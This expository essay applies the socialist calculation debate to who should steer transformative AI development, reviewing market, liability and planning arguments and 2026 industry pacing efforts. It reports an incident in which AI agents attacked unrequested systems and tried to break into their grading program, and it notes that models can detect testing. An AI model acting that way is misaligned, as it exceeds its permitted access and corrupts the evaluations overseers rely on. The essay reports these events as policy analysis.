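# Markets or deliberate planning as ways to steer transformative AI development

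## The calculation debate and the question it raises about AI

Transformative AI is AI that can do most human cognitive work and therefore change the economy and society as deeply as industrialisation did. A few companies, known as frontier developers because they train the most capable AI models, are trying to build it. They choose how fast to go, what to build first and how much to test each model before release. Their choices affect many people who are not their customers, which raises the question of who should decide how fast and how safely this technology arrives.

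In market steering, a society leaves the pace, direction and safety of AI to the separate decisions of companies, customers, investors and courts under general law. Deliberate planning instead sets one or more of these by a collective decision that binds the developers. The planner is whoever makes that decision, whether an agency, a government, a treaty body or a group of companies acting together. Many proposals combine market steering and planning.

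Between the 1920s and the 1940s, economists debated a similar choice between markets and planning for the whole economy. The calculation debate, which the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began in 1920, was about whether an economy can allocate resources rationally without markets for capital goods (goods used to make other things, such as machines, steel and rail track). What the two sides worked out about prices, knowledge and honesty applies to any planner, including one that steers AI development.

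### Mises and the missing prices

*Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (Mises, 1920) argues that a state that owned every factory, mine and railway would have no way to value the means of production, even if its officials knew exactly which finished goods people wanted most. Mises accepted that citizens of such a state could still swap their rations, such as cigars for cigarettes, and that money could circulate among them.

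*The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt 2024), a history sympathetic to Mises, sets out the reasoning in three steps. If nobody owns capital goods privately, there is no market in them. Without a market, no exchange ratios form to show how scarce each good is. Without those ratios, a decision-maker cannot tell which of the many technically possible projects are worth their cost.

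Mises used the example of a railway. A new line makes some goods cheaper to carry, but it uses up labour, iron, coal and machinery. Hours of labour and tonnes of iron cannot be added together. Prices express both the savings and the inputs in one unit. The price of iron also reflects what other users would pay for it, so a builder who cannot cover that price learns that somebody else has a better use for the metal. The socialist state could still order the line built, but only on the basis of "vague estimates".

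Mises argued that a large company's head office can move machines and staff between divisions without an auction because each division keeps accounts using prices from outside markets, where other firms buy and sell the same labour and materials. State-owned enterprises in a mostly private economy rely on outside prices in the same way. His impossibility claim therefore applies only to an economy that has abolished capital markets altogether, which limits its relevance to AI policy. A government cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model leaves the markets in chips, electricity and engineers working.

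Mises also admitted that prices leave out some things people value. Someone calculating the profit of a waterworks cannot count the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through lost tourism. Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people outside the transaction that causes it. Mises thought the omission mattered little, because people who know how highly they value beauty or health can weigh it against money directly. A community can do this when deciding about its own waterfall, but a company that sells the water doesn't have to answer to the people who walk there. Much of the case for planning AI development starts from a similar externality, the risk of accidents.

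### A board that posts prices

Socialist economists took the challenge seriously. The Polish economist Oskar Lange suggested that a statue of Mises should stand in the hall of the future Central Planning Board, to thank him for making socialists face the problem. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, Lange (1936) proposed a way around it. Households would buy consumer goods in an ordinary market. The state would own the enterprises, and a central board would set the prices of their inputs. Managers would treat those prices as fixed and look for the cheapest way to produce.

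Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins, economists in London, had argued that such a board would have to solve thousands of simultaneous equations, which nobody could do in practice. Lange replied that the board could avoid solving them by starting from any set of prices, then raising a price wherever demand exceeded supply and lowering it wherever supply exceeded demand.

Suppose the board posts a price of 10 for a tonne of steel. At that price enterprises order 120 tonnes and the mills offer 100, so orders run 20 ahead of supply and the board raises the price. It does not know that each extra unit on the price takes 10 tonnes off demand and adds 10 to supply, so that the two would balance at 11. If it simply moves the price by 0.075 for every tonne of the gap, the first rounds go like this:

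| Price | Demand | Supply | Gap | Board's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 100 | 20 short | raise by 1.5 |
| 11.5 | 105 | 115 | 10 over | lower by 0.75 |
| 10.75 | 112.5 | 107.5 | 5 short | raise by 0.375 |
| 11.125 | 108.75 | 111.25 | 2.5 over | lower by 0.1875 |

The gap halves each time, and the price approaches 11. The board needed only a count of unsold or missing steel. In 1990 the American economist Robert Heilbroner, whom Boettke and colleagues quote, described the scheme as a matter of watching warehouse inventories. He recalled that fifty years earlier people felt Lange had decisively won the argument.

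The price settles only if the step is small enough. At 0.1 per tonne, the same board's price would swing between 10 and 12 forever. At 0.15, it would go from 10 to 13, then to 7, then to 19, moving further from balance each time. To pick a safe step, the board needs some idea of how sharply buyers and mills respond to price, but the scheme's attraction had been that it didn't need this information. Lange conceded in a later essay, *The Computer and the Market* (1967), that the original proposal had assumed convergence "without question". He also made the fair point that real markets overshoot too, and that the business cycle is one of the results.

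Abba Lerner, of the London School of Economics, liked Lange's general approach but rewrote the instructions to managers. Lange had told them to produce at the lowest average cost, and wanted each industry's output to settle where the price equals that average. In *A Note on Socialist Economics*, Lerner (1936) objected that this copies the outward signs of a competitive market and can defeat its purpose. For example, a plant with spare capacity might have an average cost of 15 a tonne, mostly from money already spent on the building, while one more tonne would cost 6 to make and would sell for 9. Lange's rule would hold output down until the price rose back to 15, even though the extra tonne is worth more to its buyer than the resources used to make it. Lerner's rule was to keep expanding output as long as the price covers marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, even if the enterprise runs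 at a loss overall.

Lerner (1937), in *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics*, added that a good method of administration should leave each official "only a manageable number of things to consider". The marginal rule does that, but it also makes the whole system depend on each manager's estimate of what the next unit will cost and sell for. The economist E. F. M. Durbin had worried that such estimates are very prone to error, and Lerner answered that only better foresight can cure bad foresight. That is true, but the board still has no way to tell whether a manager's wrong estimate was honest or self-serving.

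Lange expected the planner to do better than the market in one field, long-term investment. Today's prices reflect today's techniques and wants, but a large investment changes both. His 1967 essay gives the example of the television industry, which creates the demand for television sets. He concluded that policy judgements should guide long-term investment. This is probably the part of Lange's case that best fits transformative AI, because nobody can tell from present prices what will be in demand in an economy full of such machines. A planner may not be able to predict it by other means either.

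### Knowledge that no single mind holds

By 1945 the objection to planning had shifted from the number of equations to who holds the facts that go into them. Lange and Lerner had taken the facts about costs, techniques and wants as given, and had asked how to calculate with them. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that these facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. This is called dispersed knowledge, and no one person holds all of it.

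In Hayek's everyday examples, a shipper makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and someone else knows of an idle machine or a surplus that could cover a gap while deliveries are late. Such knowledge is local and goes stale within days. It is also hard to pass on to a central office, which works from statistics. These necessarily combine things that differ in place and quality, even though the right decision may depend on those differences. Some of the knowledge is tacit, which means its holder can use it but cannot fully put it into words. An experienced engineer, for example, may sense that a process is about to go wrong. Hayek did not use the term "tacit knowledge" in his 1945 essay, though the essay dwells on how much people rely on rules and habits they do not understand.

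Hayek argued that prices let people who each know little fit their plans together. His example was tin. When a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, its price rises. Users of tin economise, and some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, so users of the substitutes economise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know the cause. The change in price is a price signal, from which buyers and sellers learn that a thing has become scarcer or more plentiful without having to learn why.

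A board that posts prices also sends signals, so much of the remaining disagreement is about change. In the steel table, supply and demand stay fixed for four rounds and all steel is the same. If a furnace failed in the third round, 11 would no longer be the right price, and a mill and customer free to bargain might agree on a new one that afternoon. In Hayek's view, economic problems arise only because circumstances change, so an unchanging economy would be easy to plan.

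The other part of the disagreement is about where the facts come from. Lerner's first rule told managers to produce at the lowest total cost, as if they could look the figure up. Hayek pointed out that factories with the same equipment produce at widely different costs, and that in a competitive industry, keeping costs from rising takes a constant struggle. On this view, nobody knows the lowest cost of steel until rivals have tried to undercut one another, so competition creates some of the knowledge that prices then spread. Later writers of the Austrian school, the tradition of Mises and Hayek, went further. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) contains the claim that without private ownership and free enterprise, the information which coordinates a society "cannot be created" at all. That seems too strong as a general rule, since public laboratories and armies also discover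 things. It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that even a planner's perfect questionnaire may get no answer, because nobody has yet had reason to discover one.

Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge available, although somebody still has to choose the experts. His argument therefore depends on the kind of knowledge a decision requires. Whether the knowledge that AI safety requires can be gathered in one place, perhaps with the help of AI itself, is an empirical question that cannot be settled from his 1945 essay.

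Lange never really responded to this version of the argument. *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* (Kowalik, 1987) reports that Lange received an earlier article of Hayek's in the summer of 1940, promised to reply in the autumn, and did so only a quarter of a century later. Kowalik guesses that Lange's views had been moving towards a mixed economy with a full market mechanism.

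### Why anyone should tell the planner the truth

Many economists came to regard the debate as a draw. Price theory could show, as Myerson (2007) explained in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, that free markets allocate resources efficiently under certain conditions, but not that a command economy would do any worse. Economists needed a way to compare the two systems in the same terms. Hayek had supplied part of it by treating institutions as means of communicating dispersed information. Mathematical economists built on this idea. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), they at first mostly compared institutions by the resources needed to send and process messages. In 1972 the economist Leonid Hurwicz asked what incentive people would have to send truthful messages.

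The manager of a state steelworks may be the only person who knows what its steel costs to make. The manager can overstate that cost to the steel board and keep the difference as slack or unaudited profit. The board can still complete its calculations, but it will be using false numbers.

Markets have the same trouble, as an example in Myerson's lecture shows. A seller and a buyer bargain over a single object. It is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer, with even odds in each case, and each knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between. If the object is worth 0 to the seller and the seller admits this, the price will be 10 or 50 depending on the buyer, for an average gain of 30. If the seller claims 80 instead, half the time there is no sale, but the other half the price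 is 90, for an average gain of 45. So the seller lies, and some sales that would have helped both sides never happen.

The mediator's plan lacks what Hurwicz called incentive compatibility. Rules are incentive compatible when each party does best by acting honestly and as the rules intend. The idea grew out of a problem with public goods, which many people can enjoy at once and which the provider cannot withhold from those who do not pay, such as a flood wall around a town. The American economist Paul Samuelson had argued in 1954 that if the town charges each household according to its benefit, each household has a reason to understate the benefit. Hurwicz set out to make this precise and found that the same problem arises with private goods whenever competition is less than perfect (Myerson, 2009, *Fundamental theory of institutions*), so misreporting is not unique to planned economies.

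Myerson then examined the dispute with two simple models of a manager who needs outside capital for a project. In the first, only the manager knows how likely the project is to succeed. The state has an advantage here because it can pay a flat wage whatever the manager reports, so the manager gains nothing by lying. Under competitive lending, managers with poor prospects pose as managers with good ones to get the same terms. In the second model, success depends on conduct that nobody else can observe, and the state's advantage disappears. A manager with little wealth has little to lose from failure, so the state must offer a generous bonus for success, let some managers be rich enough to put up a stake of their own, or force people into the job and punish them when projects fail.

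These toy models do not show how large either effect would be in practice, but they do show why the debate could not produce a general answer. How well a planner does depends on whether the difficulty is that people have private knowledge or that they act unobserved, and with a frontier developer it may well be both.

### Three questions that often run together

AI has revived the calculation debate, and three different questions now tend to travel under its name.

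The first question is whether AI could plan an economy. By 1967, Lange thought computers had more or less settled the matter. Lange's essay answered Hayek and Robbins with "So what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations for prices in less than a second. But Lange allowed that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that the market would still have to confirm a computer's forecast. The economist Duncan Foley has renewed the point about computing power. Boettke and colleagues reply that it treats the debate as a problem about finding equilibrium prices, which is not what Mises and Hayek meant. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* shows how much this first question leaves open, because it deals with how to meet a list of output targets and expressly sets aside how the authorities arrive at the list.

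Another question is whether AI will centralise firms and states. If machines make it easy to collect reports and supervise work, one head office or ministry might run what used to take hundreds of separate organisations. Such centralisation may change how many developers there are to steer, but forecasting it does not settle who ought to steer them.

The remaining question, who should steer AI development, is the only one at issue here, and answering the others does not answer it. Someone may believe that no computer will ever replace the steel market and still want a binding limit on dangerous models, or may expect machines to run a planned economy very well and still distrust any committee deciding when to build them.

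The fate of Soviet planning also doesn't settle whether planning could steer AI development. Heilbroner, a socialist, wrote in 1990 that Mises had been right, and many people agreed, though opinion has since shifted again. But Soviet planners had to set 22 million prices and 460,000 wage rates, according to a foreword to Mises's essay by Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist and fierce critic of the system. A body that decides when a model is safe enough to release has far fewer decisions to make and a functioning economy around it. Those decisions may still be hard, and a single error could do more harm than mispricing a tonne of steel. Myerson cautions that people can always propose an institution unlike any in history, so judging it takes theory as well as the historical record.

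The choice between market steering and deliberate planning is also a matter of degree. Hayek insisted that the dispute in the 1940s was about who should plan, one authority for everybody or many people each for themselves, and not about whether to plan. A frontier developer is itself a small planned economy, whose managers assign staff and computing power by instruction but use market prices in the accounts. Every market, in turn, depends on law. Myerson begins with the ancient Greek writer Xenophon, whose model citizen oversees the workers on his farm and then returns to the city, because he can keep his title to the land only by taking part in the city's politics. Companies that compete to build AI likewise depend on collective decisions about property, contract and liability, and under almost any plan for AI they would still hire, buy and sell.

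Proposals differ in which decisions would be made collectively and who would make them. Some people now advocate letting an industry plan for itself, and an agreement among frontier developers to keep to a common pace would be an example. Hayek called this kind of arrangement monopoly and described it as a halfway house between central planning and competition, which few people like when they see it.

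## The case for letting competition and general law steer AI

Hayek preferred competition to both central planning and planning by organized industries, and a number of lawyers and economists now apply his reasons to AI. They argue that nobody yet knows which methods will make advanced AI safe, and that many parties trying different methods will learn more than one office following one plan. A rule written in advance stops some of those trials and locks in early mistakes, while companies that sell unreliable systems lose customers and face lawsuits. In their view, competition and general law together should therefore produce safe AI sooner than an agency would. General law applies to everybody whatever tools they use, and includes the law of contract, fraud and negligence. In English-speaking countries much of it is common law, which judges build up case by case.

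### Safety as a discovery

In *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, an essay from the International Center for Law & Economics, Jeffrey Depp argues that no government, federal or state, can regulate AI effectively. Depp, a lawyer who draws on Mises and Hayek, treats uncertainty as a permanent feature of innovation that better data and forecasting will not remove. Few experts foresaw what people would do with the internet or the smartphone. In *Only Markets Can Regulate AI*, Depp makes the same point about dangers, which often stay unknown until people use the technology.

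Hayek called competition a "discovery procedure". The Montreal Economic Institute's *Markets and Machines* explains that entrepreneurs test ideas, earn profits when they are right and bear losses when they are wrong. Competition could make AI safer in the same way, without officials having to know beforehand which methods will work. Suppose several companies sell models that draft legal documents, and all the models sometimes invent court cases. One company adds a second model to check the drafts, another makes its model quote from a database, and a third pays people to review the drafts. Within months law firms know whose drafts they can trust, and the other companies copy the most reliable one or lose business.

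In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Hayek's distinction between scientific and local knowledge to self-driving cars. To write good rules for them, lawmakers would have to understand the sensors and software, as well as local driving habits, roads and weather, and how much risk each person will accept for convenience. Experts can supply the technical knowledge, though they often work for the industry and may bend the rules in its favour. Nobody can supply all the local knowledge, because people often do not know their own preferences until they have to choose. Dickinson, for example, had recently bought a house and could not have said how much fire insurance was right for it until it was time to decide.

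Dickinson also argues that lawmakers can hardly expect to get generative AI right when scientists have studied alcohol for a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because forbidding a plain danger takes much less knowledge than finding the best amount of something for everybody. Governments limit drinking before driving without having settled whether moderate drinking is healthy.

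### How rules freeze mistakes

When elevators were new, American courts handled accidents under the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, a rule that suited the elevator operators' union. Dickinson, who tells this history, worries less that legislators will pick an unwise standard than that organised groups will shape it and that it will stay in force after the machine it was written for is gone.

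The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from the 1980s, did more damage. It made it a crime to exceed one's authorised access to a computer. As computers spread into daily life, the government interpreted this to cover people who were allowed to use a system but used it for a purpose its owner forbade. Under that interpretation, embellishing an online dating profile could be a crime. The Supreme Court rejected it by six votes to three in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had searched a number-plate database for private reasons. Dickinson uses the case to show how badly a technology-specific statute can age. But lower courts had disagreed about the question for decades before the Supreme Court settled it, and leaving AI to the courts would require them to act much faster.

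In the United States, each new agency rule requires analyses, internal reviews and preparation for lawsuits. Dickinson follows the administrative lawyer Thomas McGarity in arguing that this burden has left agencies slow or unwilling to revise their rules, though they could in principle keep them up to date. Dickinson therefore prefers standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, to rules, such as a posted speed limit, where technology changes quickly. A court decides what a standard means after it learns the facts of a case.

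A computing threshold proposed for regulating AI already seems to be going out of date. Many proposals for international agreements would monitor large computing clusters because they assume that only very large training runs produce dangerous models. In December 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that it had trained most of the models it released that year with no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) concluded that computers outside any monitoring scheme may soon be powerful enough to matter, if they aren't already. Another contributor replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. Even so, the parties to a treaty with a fixed threshold would now have reason to reconsider it.

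General law should become outdated more slowly than AI-specific rules because it doesn't refer to a particular technology. ChatGPT once produced the false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Dickinson argues that courts need no new law for such cases, since defamation has never required that a person write the words. A company is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the company keeps publishing it after learning of it. Dickinson concedes that some cases will be harder. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, nobody may be able to tell whether the code or the training data was at fault. Courts could then presume the company was negligent and require it to prove otherwise, as they have sometimes done with other products.

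### What the advocates would let government do

These writers agree about how little is known, but they disagree about what government should do. Truth on the Market's *Too Much Order, Too Soon* objects even to a non-binding "term sheet" between the White House and the industry, because boards, investors and customers might adopt its idea of responsible AI before the market had tested any alternative. In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, on the same site, Marar (2026) wants a clear federal baseline in place of fifty state regimes. Depp's essay on ignorance stops short of recommending a regulatory vacuum, but it leaves a regulator little to do. Dickinson accepts that new technology sometimes calls for new law, provided that such changes are "rare, modest, and general".

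The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* proposes that Congress stop the states from restricting AI without giving federal agencies new powers to do so instead. It makes an exception for AI used as a weapon of war or modified for crime, and it counts the regulation of nuclear weapons as a success. This is a large concession, because if society need not wait for trial and error before regulating weapons, the dispute is partly about which AI systems are dangerous enough to be treated the same way.

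Marinho (2025), in *A arrogância fatal da regulação da inteligência artificial* ("the fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence"), answers the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in *Harms of AI* (2021) that markets do not price AI's social costs and that regulation must come before the damage becomes irreversible. Marinho relies on reputation, contracts and existing liability, and gives more weight than the American writers to voluntary bodies such as the Partnership on AI, in which large technology companies develop good practice together.

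Much of Marinho's article follows AI's supply chain from lithium mines in Chile through chip factories in Taiwan to data centres and finished products, to argue that no authority could know enough to regulate all of it. That is an argument against trying to run the whole chain. But Acemoglu's proposals, as Marinho lists them, are for specialist agencies, safety and transparency standards, legal responsibility, international coordination and limits on high-risk uses, and an agency can forbid a use without knowing how to mine lithium. Marinho is more convincing in warning that an early rule may freeze a technology before its safer versions are developed. If the law prescribes today's best safety test, a company has little reason to invent a better one, and may even break the law by switching to it.

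Notice & Comment's *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation* also begins with Hayek, but concludes that agencies should stop assuming they can get a rule right the first time and should regulate in ways that allow revision. Ignorance alone therefore does not justify leaving AI to the market. The case for the market also requires believing that agencies learn more slowly than companies and courts do, which may be true of some institutions and false of others.

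Another group fears a single dominant AI system more than it fears regulators. In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe markets as a kind of superintelligence made of people. It works because its members want different things and so explore different parts of the world. A superintelligent corporation could still miss that people on one street want a coffee shop. They oppose a "singleton", one AI system or steering committee with total control over the world, because it would be a single point of failure and would need vast surveillance to plan well. They propose AI models that individuals tune on their own tacit knowledge, so that people still have something to contribute.

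Drago and Laine admit in a footnote that a government can rule a territory while badly mismanaging it, so ignorance would not keep a singleton from power. Having many systems also helps with some failures more than others. If one company's model gives bad medical advice, doctors can use a different one. But if any one model could cause a catastrophe by itself, each additional developer raises the risk. Ten developers, each with an independent 1 per cent risk, have a combined risk of almost 10 per cent. A society can have many competing systems and still hold all of them to a common safety standard.

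### A practice that spread from one developer to another

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI took up a safety practice that Anthropic had introduced. Outside testers had often examined only the finished version of a model, shortly before release. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by pledging the same.

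*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to let evaluators from several organisations see what its own risk assessors see. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Wheatley (2026) reported on the plan on 17 September in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on this kind of access.

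On 16 November, OpenAI named four outside assessors, including METR and the research group Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the group's staff would spend six weeks on site, judging how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

This looks much like the process Hayek described. Nobody had to work out the right form of access in advance, and two companies are now trying different versions that others can compare. According to Mowshowitz, no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

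It is harder to say that competition for customers produced the result, because politics also played a part. OpenAI presented its programme as meeting commitments under the White House Accord, and Anthropic offered its measurements as part of a debate about slowing frontier development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the access Altman had offered, and Mowshowitz reached the same judgement. A law firm that receives bad drafts can change supplier, but no customer pays for an evaluator's access or notices when it shrinks. Neither version has run long enough to show whether it prevents accidents.

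Rivalry also limited what others could learn. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Users of tin need to know only its price, but a developer that wants to copy a safety finding usually needs the details, which competitors have reason to hide. Brookings' *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* makes the more general point that an unregulated market may not provide enough incentive for early research, because the first researcher pays for a discovery that others copy cheaply.

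A second exchange followed within weeks. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But Pachocki had proposed the measure as a basis for common limits, which each developer would refuse to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. By copying each other, the two companies had come close to the industry self-planning that Hayek disliked.

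### Catastrophes that have not happened

The argument depends on feedback. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, an essay in Hayek's tradition, says that people learn they are wrong through prices and market processes. The Daily Economy's essay takes this feedback for granted when it asserts that AI's errors "become visible instantly". That is nearly true of a chatbot that insults its users, but a catastrophe that has not happened does not change prices or drive away customers.

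Customers can identify a careless developer more easily when failures are frequent than when they are rare. Suppose a careful developer's model gives a seriously wrong answer once in 1,000 queries and a careless developer's once in 100. After 10,000 queries to each, customers have seen about 10 errors from the first and 100 from the second, so they know which to buy. Now suppose the same figures are each developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The careful developer has a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one (0.999<sup>10</sup>), and the careless developer has a 90 per cent chance (0.99<sup>10</sup>). Both will therefore probably have clean records after a decade, and the careless developer has probably spent less on safety and can charge lower prices.

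Prices can reflect forecasts as well as news. The price of tin may rise when traders expect a mine to close, because traders who guess right make money. But a trader who correctly predicts a catastrophe that destroys the market can't collect the profit. This is one reason some people who otherwise favour markets make an exception for AI. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, by an economist who has written a free-market textbook, argues that anyone who expects smarter-than-human AI to pose an existential risk should expect markets to make that risk worse.

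Defenders of the market make a similar complaint about regulation. When a rule prevents a medical breakthrough, nobody sees the loss, and The Daily Economy's essay notes that officials get the blame for accidents but never for too much caution. That seems right, and it means both sides rely partly on losses that nobody can see. Unlike an irreversible catastrophe, however, a delay can end, although the medicine then comes too late for some patients.

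Near misses can fill part of the gap. If a hundred near misses occur for every catastrophe, the careless developer in the example has about ten in a decade and the careful one has about one, which is enough to tell them apart. Near misses can also prompt new methods. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to argue that evaluators need to be inside the company before a model is finished. The trouble arose long before there was a finished model, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. But outsiders learn from a near miss only if they hear about it, and a company may prefer to keep quiet. The ratio of near misses to disasters may also change as models become more capable. Apollo adds that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so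 a clean result may mean little.

Reputation works well for qualities customers can observe. Dickinson cites the economists' term "credence goods" for things whose quality buyers cannot easily check even after purchase. Protection against a rare catastrophe is one such good, and most of the people it protects are not customers. Publicity can still influence companies on matters customers never see, as it may have with the embedded evaluators. Hadfield and Freedman warn in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that such voluntary efforts can weaken political support for binding rules while giving only the appearance of accountability.

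Under common law, a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care before anyone is hurt. This incentive should work best for accidents of moderate size, where there are victims who can sue and the company can afford to pay them. Dickinson wants legal responses to come "after the harm, not before the idea", but after a near miss there is often no injured person to bring a case, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no solvent company to sue.

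An insurer that charged careless developers higher premiums would put a price on catastrophic risk before any harm occurred. In principle, this reply fits Hayek's argument best. Hadfield and Freedman object that insurers cannot price AI risk without clear liability standards, which only government can set. If they are right, the market could price catastrophe only after government had decided who must pay for it.

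A defender of markets can reply that an agency, too, receives no signal from a catastrophe that has not happened. That is true, and officials who claimed to know the right precaution would deserve the scepticism that Depp and Dickinson recommend. But an agency can make companies look for dangers without knowing what they will find. It can require tests that no customer would pay for and reports of near misses that companies would rather not mention. Officials may choose the tests badly, but companies competing for customers have little reason to run them at all unless they are pushed by their own staff, bad publicity or the prospect of a lawsuit.

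## The case for steering AI by a deliberate collective decision

People can want a collective plan for AI and still think that markets work well elsewhere. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, the economist James Miller credits markets with making most people in rich countries richer than medieval kings. Miller still fears that markets are leading to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that nobody can control and that "probably kills everyone". The essay starts with a noisy bakery and moves on to harms that are progressively harder to deal with.

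### From a noisy bakery to AI

In Smith's account, a baker makes good bread to earn money, and customers benefit whether or not the baker cares about them. But the bakery's noise is an externality, because it also reaches neighbours who buy no bread. Shoppers are unlikely to correct it, even if most of them prefer quiet bakeries. A bakery that spends nothing on soundproofing can charge less, and each shopper buys the cheaper loaf because one purchase hardly changes the noise.

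When there are only a few neighbours, they can bargain with the bakery. Suppose that baking at night earns the bakery 50 a week and costs the street 80 in lost sleep. The neighbours could pay the bakery 60 a week to stop, and both sides would gain. If the neighbours had a legal right to quiet, the bakery would have to pay them at least 80 to carry on, which is more than it earns from baking at night, so the night baking would stop either way. Economists call this result the Coase theorem, after Ronald Coase. It requires clear rights and low bargaining costs.

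Now suppose the bakery fills a whole city with smoke. It cannot negotiate with every resident, and few people will leave the city to escape the smoke. Local politics can still deal with the problem, and it helps that inspectors can measure smoke. Miller thinks even imperfect governments manage air pollution fairly well, since almost all cities in wealthy countries have clean air.

If the smoke spreads around the world, no city or country can stop it alone. Governments have to cooperate, and they are much worse at that than at governing at home. Miller compares this to climate change, which remains hard to deal with even though most governments accept the danger and many economists favour a carbon tax.

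Another complication is that the benefits of AI come now and the harm comes later. A homeowner who plans to sell this year still has a reason to repair a roof that will fail in ten years, because buyers will pay more for a sound one. Politicians have no similar way to gain now from preventing later harm, so Miller expects them to put off dealing with it, as American politicians have done with the country's underfunded benefit programmes.

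Finally, people disagree about whether the smoke is harmful and when its effects will appear, and politicians do not understand how it works. Miller thinks this describes the existential risk from AI. The profits are immediate and may run to trillions of dollars, while the catastrophe is global, uncertain and some way off. Even employees who expect catastrophe can tell themselves that resigning would achieve little, because somebody almost as good would take the job.

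Much of this argument counts against governments as well as markets. By the last step, Miller has taken away effective national law, far-sighted politicians and agreement about the facts, all of which a public planner would need. And if AI poses little existential risk, there is no market failure of this kind to correct.

Events have weakened the last two steps somewhat. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that AI agents have hacked government websites and companies, so politicians now have some present harm to respond to. In the best-known case, the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the incident one of two reasons for wanting to slow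 AI development. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own improvement.

### Letting competitors agree to slow down

Miller doubts that governments will step in, and would instead let AI companies collude to slow the race to superintelligence. Antitrust law exists largely to stop such collusion, and Adam Smith warned that people in the same trade rarely meet without conspiring against the public. Cartels usually harm customers by holding back what they sell, but Miller wants AI companies to hold back.

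Miller admits that the companies would earn higher profits and innovate less, and that they might become too powerful or even use their position to take over the world. A cartel can also collapse, because each member gains by secretly breaking the agreement while the others keep to it.

In September 2026 the idea became a practical proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) set out three steps: evaluators inside each company, common limits among developers in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026), the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

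Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies illegally coordinated a slowdown at the expense of their paying subscribers. Companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out, as reported in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators were more receptive and tried to write an exemption into law, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the companies' request as a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks.

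In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge their agreement. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition at all, and cited a case in which the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids endanger the public.

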